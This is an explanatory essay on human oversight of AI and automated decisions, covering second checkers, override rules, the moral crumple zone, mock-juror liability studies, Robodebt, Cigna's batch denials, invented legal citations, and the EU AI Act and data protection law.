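A person can therefore be a better second checker than a more accurate AI. Suppose the first AI misses 10% of errors. If a second AI also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the first AI's, both miss 4.6% of errors. If the second checker is instead a person who misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1, both miss 3.2%. But at a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier benefits example, the person and the first AI would both miss 6.8%, so the advantage depends on the person missing different errors from the first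 AI.

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* offers some evidence that combining human and AI judgments improves accuracy. It describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different errors. The study combined separate diagnoses, so it does not support letting one person overrule the AI.

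### Three compromises

The office could accept an override only if the caseworker cites a fact missing from the AI's input, a visible malfunction or an exception in the rules. Suppose 200 of the 600 overrides in the earlier example rest on a new fact, and 150 of those are right. The other 400 rest on a different reading of the same evidence, and 90 of those are right. Allowing only the first group would raise accuracy to 96%, while allowing all 600 would lower it to 93.8%.

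The radiology experiment supports the idea that new facts help, but none of these studies tested the rule. The rule would block the 90 correct overrides in the second group, and caseworkers might learn to cite whichever ground gets an override accepted. The office should audit each ground separately and keep only those that pass the override test.

Under a **second-opinion rule**, an override takes effect only if another person supports it. With 240 right overrides and 360 wrong ones, this raises accuracy above the AI's only if the second person upholds right overrides at more than 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones. Upholding 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones would bring accuracy to 95.8% and would require 600 extra reviews.

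A second person may share the first person's doubts, as the arbiters in the London breast screening study often did when they rejected the AI's correct recalls. As in parallel checking, the second person should judge the item before seeing either answer. A second AI would be riskier because it may repeat the first AI's mistake and reject a correct override.

One option is to move people from checking single items to overseeing the whole system. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people should shift towards specifying the task, verifying results and overseeing the system. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so this is only an association. Dividing a task is also different from monitoring an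 AI that does all of it.

Monitoring can catch a general decline quickly. Suppose the office checks 100 random items a week and investigates if it finds 10 or more errors. An AI that is 95% accurate would trigger a false alarm about once every 35 weeks. If its accuracy fell to 90%, the office would have a 55% chance of noticing each week and would notice after about two weeks on average. The checkers would still need practice on ordinary cases, since Toma and Yusupov warn that automating easy work leaves clinicians with only the hardest cases.

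A fault confined to rare items is much harder to find this way. If the AI began to misjudge every household with a self-employed member, and those were 1% of cases, the weekly sample would contain about one. Appeals might reveal the fault sooner if someone reads them together and looks for a pattern.

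## Who answers for the final decision

When a household appeals, the benefits office has to explain who made the decision and why. If the office prints the reviewer's name on every decision letter, including those for the 9,330 records the AI cleared, the reviewer appears to have approved all 38 remaining errors, although only 18 of them reached the reviewer's screen. The reviewer could then be blamed for the other 20, which the workflow gave them no real chance to catch.

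### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but so did the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor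 running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Even a careless operator can take more than their share of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that a phone had distracted the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages, but prosecutors did not charge the company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical version, in which a chatbot recommends unsafe medicines and the nurse assigned to supervise it takes the blame for not noticing.

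People seem to assign blame this way even when nothing shows that the human made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to consider a harmful mistake by a bank's lending team, such as discrimination against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the description did not identify which member had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants held the person 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that person. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having little freedom to act differently, and so see the human as the one who could have prevented the mistake. They did not preregister the four experiments, all of which used bank loans.

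People may feel less responsible for a decision when they have no choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, while an AI limited them to one, two, four or six actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one action felt less responsible than those with more, but people with two actions did not differ significantly from those with six.

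People with a choice therefore felt more responsible, even though no choice could have prevented the crash they had just seen. They had also made more mistakes in the earlier emergencies, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a reviewer given "approve" and "reject" buttons could accept blame in the same way, even if nothing on the screen showed which was right.

### Conditions for effective oversight

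Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold. These conditions offer a way to tell fair blame from unfair blame. The last column applies each condition to the benefits office.

| Condition | What the person needs | How the office could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would change the outcome | It pays the household before the review |
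| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | The screen shows a verdict without the pay stub |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The work is so monotonous that nobody could stay attentive |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | It rewards speed and discourages overrides |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, and the fourth also makes that person effective. A reviewer who could have caught an error but did not care is therefore responsible for it. The benefits reviewer did not know about the 20 errors that the AI never flagged and had no power over them, so others are responsible for those. Whether the reviewer is responsible for the 18 wrongly dismissed flags depends on what the reviewer could see and how much time the office allowed. Several people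 can be responsible for the same error. Sterz and colleagues caution against using their definition as a template for legal liability.

Ben Green raised a broader objection in a 2022 article on human oversight of government algorithms. After examining 41 policies, Green argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight such policies require. Requiring human oversight can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can defend a tool by pointing to the person in charge of it, and blame that person when the tool fails. Green proposed that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that people can oversee it, and then submit that case to public review.

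Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as more mixed, since operators in some studies did catch automated errors. The two positions are compatible in practice. If tests with deliberately planted errors show that reviewers catch most serious mistakes, an office can reasonably count human review as a safeguard. Without such evidence, it should assess the AI's risks as though no one were checking its output.

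### Whether accountability makes people check

Holding people accountable for their decisions might encourage them to check more carefully. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiment. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result among 52 students who identified targets with an automated aid. Students made more errors when the aid was 60% reliable than when it was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

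The effect of accountability is less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, regardless of what the researchers had told them. This comparison cannot show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

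Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two kinds of instruction on people choosing job applicants with an AI's help. Participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when told that it could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Expecting to explain a particular choice to someone may have more effect than reading a general statement about responsibility, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

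Accountability can also discourage the overrides it is meant to encourage. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may accept a doubtful output because they cannot think of a good enough explanation for overriding it. In a related finding by Beck and colleagues, workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer of the AI's values. An office that wants reviewers to explain themselves should therefore ask for reasons whether they accept or reject the AI's answer.

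### What mock jurors decided

Legal liability gives professionals another reason to agree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of two cases, a patient was suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned its error rate.

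The same research group later varied when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and missed the bleed both times. The table combines the two experiments.

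| What jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often scans it clears are abnormal | about 33% |
| The AI found it | nearly 75% |
| Later experiment: the AI found it, one reading | 74.7% |
| Later experiment: the AI found it, one reading before the AI's result and one after | 52.9% |

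Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look considerably worse than having no AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that this pushes radiologists to agree with the AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests. The jurors considered only a missed bleed, not a patient who had needless tests because a radiologist accepted a false alarm. If the benefits reviewer faced the same incentive, the reviewer's safest response would be to accept all 490 false alarms.

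Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result almost removed the penalty, bringing the figure close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI. But the researchers changed both the order and the number of readings, so jurors may have given credit for the independent first judgement or only for the extra effort. Testing two readings, both after the AI's result, would have separated these explanations.

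The protection also benefits the radiologist rather than the patient, who suffered the same injury in both versions. The radiologists at Mars kept nearly all their first answers, so a hospital could adopt a similar workflow and reduce its legal risk without catching more errors. The percentages are evidence of how ordinary people think about disagreement with an AI, but they do not predict verdicts, because real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before trial.

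In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) looked at treatment decisions in the United States and Germany. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers included 248 German physicians as well as 2,560 members of the public. Everyone read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table groups the results by the dose the patient received.

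| Who gave the rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every row, respondents rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among the US public, for the standard dose among the German public and for the nonstandard dose among the physicians. (The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", evidently a typo.) The tendency to favour agreement with the AI is therefore not limited to American juries. The effect was fairly weak, though, and all the averages were on the "reasonable" side of the scale.

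### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency removed a human check from its data matching and kept acting on the results. The matching was ordinary and did not use machine learning. The agency had long compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people on benefits declared. Before Robodebt, staff investigated when the two disagreed, for instance by asking the person or the employer for payslips showing when the person had earned the money.

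From 2015, the government replaced most of this work. The agency wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to explain it, increasingly through a website. If they did not reply or could not produce the records, the system divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly declares no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. The annual total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate A$13,000 of undeclared income for a period when the person earned nothing.

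The mismatch was a reasonable flag, but the scheme mistakenly treated it as proof of which record was wrong. It also left recipients to check the agency's figure, although many no longer had payslips from years earlier and did not understand how the agency had reached it. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far more than staff could have investigated by the old method.

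In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal" and criticised ministers and senior officials by name. It could trace responsibility to them partly because documents had survived, including internal legal advice from 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation.

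### Cigna's batch denials

Robodebt had too few human reviewers. At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors signed every decision, but the news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that they did so without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it. If they did not match, the system prepared a denial and added it to a batch. A company doctor then signed the batch, and the patient received a bill.

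A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each claim, still a short time to read a medical file, would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and that sped up payment for routine procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Many US states require a doctor to exercise medical judgement before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, and Cigna's response does not show that a doctor did so for each claim.

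The doctors were only partly a moral crumple zone. If they could have opened a file, they had some power to prevent a wrong denial, so they share responsibility for it. But Cigna built a process in which signing 50 claims at once was normal, and no doctor could have read the files at that pace. Blaming only the doctor who signed would leave that process in place.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

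Courts have readily held lawyers responsible for false citations produced by AI. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and at first stood by them.

Penalties have since grown more severe. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fabrications either. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama found that fines were not an effective deterrent and removed three lawyers from a case. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two had put their names to the filings without checking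 the citations.

By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide about material invented by AI. More cases followed in 2026, including the Florida case in which a lawyer said he had submitted the wrong draft. The database counts decisions that mention the problem, so it cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain false citations.

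Blaming the person who signed is easier to justify for a legal filing than in the benefits office or at Three Mile Island. A lawyer can look up every citation in an independent source, usually within minutes, and can delay or correct the filing. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe are therefore generally met. They may not be met when a junior lawyer receives 200 citations with one hour left before the deadline, in which case the supervisor who set the deadline shares the responsibility.

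### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits and many used in recruitment, education and medical devices. The rules would not normally cover a newsroom's summary tool or a company's code reviewer.

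Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Sterz and colleagues read the article as setting a minimum level of effectiveness. But the article does not specify a catch rate, and it is much easier to demonstrate that overseers are aware of automation bias than that they catch errors.

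Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. How much the second person adds depends on how separate the two checks are, and both verifiers start from the match the AI proposed. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

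Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An employer that lets a reviewer reject the system's output but allows no time to do so would have trouble showing that it had provided the necessary support.

The order of human and AI work can affect whether any of these duties apply. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Act's listed areas, such as education or public benefits, is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. A system can qualify for this exemption if it only improves the result of a completed human activity, or if it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's introductory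 text gives the example of an AI that checks a teacher's marks afterwards for inconsistencies. It would be hard to exempt the system if it proposed the marks instead.

A human-first workflow may therefore be exempt from rules that apply to an AI-first workflow, but putting the AI second does not guarantee an exemption. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Scoring a household's likelihood of fraud would almost certainly count as profiling, though comparing a pay stub with a wage entry may not. The provider must also document why it considers the system exempt. The Article 6(3) exemption does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, so a mammography system would not qualify even if radiologists always read the scans first.

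The exemption makes sense if the person's first judgement is complete and careful. If staff start relying on the later AI check and become less careful in their own work, the AI has more influence over the outcome than its place in the sequence suggests. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue final ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

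None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments published on 24 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems in the listed areas already on the market before the new date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A European benefits office could therefore run an existing checker for more than three years before it has to comply with Article 14.

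### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

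European data protection authorities have said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by adding a person at the end. Under their guidance, the oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would probably not meet that standard.

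The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her credit score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled differently, neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA had not made it and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

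After this ruling, an organisation cannot assume that a human signature takes an AI-first workflow outside Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how far the final decision relies on the AI's output. The court set no numerical test, and a high rate of agreement with the AI proves little on its own. Evidence that reviewers consult other information, and change the outcome when that information justifies it, would be more persuasive.

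The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act is more permissive than the GDPR about solely automated decisions. Organisations may generally make significant decisions this way if they inform people, let them comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

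Under the UK rule, an organisation with weak human review may do better to admit that the decision is automated and provide the required safeguards. The person affected then has a right to human intervention, which could be more useful than approval by a reviewer who never opened the file.

### Records that let responsibility be traced

An organisation needs records from the time of the decision to show that a review was meaningful, or to find out why it failed. These records need to contain more than an approval log with a name and a date.

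| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The AI's version, threshold and routing rule, and who approved them | Who answers for errors that never reached a person |
| The output and evidence on the reviewer's screen | Whether the reviewer could have seen the error |
| When the reviewer opened and closed the item, and how many others they had to check | Whether they had time to find it |
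| The reviewer's first answer, if any, the AI's answer and the final version | What changed, and at which step |
| A short reason for the decision | Whether the reviewer considered the relevant evidence |

The first row matters because the reviewer is only one of the people who oversee the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. A further layer of oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, the 20 unflagged errors are a matter for systemic oversight.

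Time records are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim did not read the file, but one who had it open for five minutes might have been checking it carefully or taking a phone call. If managers made review time a target, reviewers would soon leave files open to meet it, so it is safer to use the times to find impossible workloads than to rank staff.

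If reviewers must explain their decision only when they override the AI, agreeing with it becomes the easier choice. The office could instead ask reviewers to give a one-sentence reason for a random sample of all their decisions and to name the document they relied on. A reviewer who has just read the document can name it in a few seconds, but an answer is awkward to invent without reading it.

For remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires logs to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. In Robodebt letters, the Australian government asked people about income from years before, and an office that deletes its logs after six months could not explain such a decision. It should keep them for at least as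 long as someone can appeal or the office can reclaim money.

Records can also be used against the reviewer. A log of each disagreement with the AI would show a court that the reviewer disagreed with it, which is what mock jurors punished. The office should therefore store the AI's measured error rates alongside the decisions. Jurors in Bernstein's experiment were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learned the error rate. Without it, a correct flag that someone dismissed looks like an obvious warning, even if 73% of such flags were false.

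Suppose a household appeals over the wage entry of $1,480 that should have been $1,840. The log shows that the AI flagged it, that both figures were on the screen, and that the reviewer dismissed the flag after 40 seconds. On that evidence, the reviewer made the mistake. But the log also shows that the office had assigned this reviewer all 670 flags for one seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about 40 seconds each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer had time for only 150. The manager who set the workload would also have to answer for the error.
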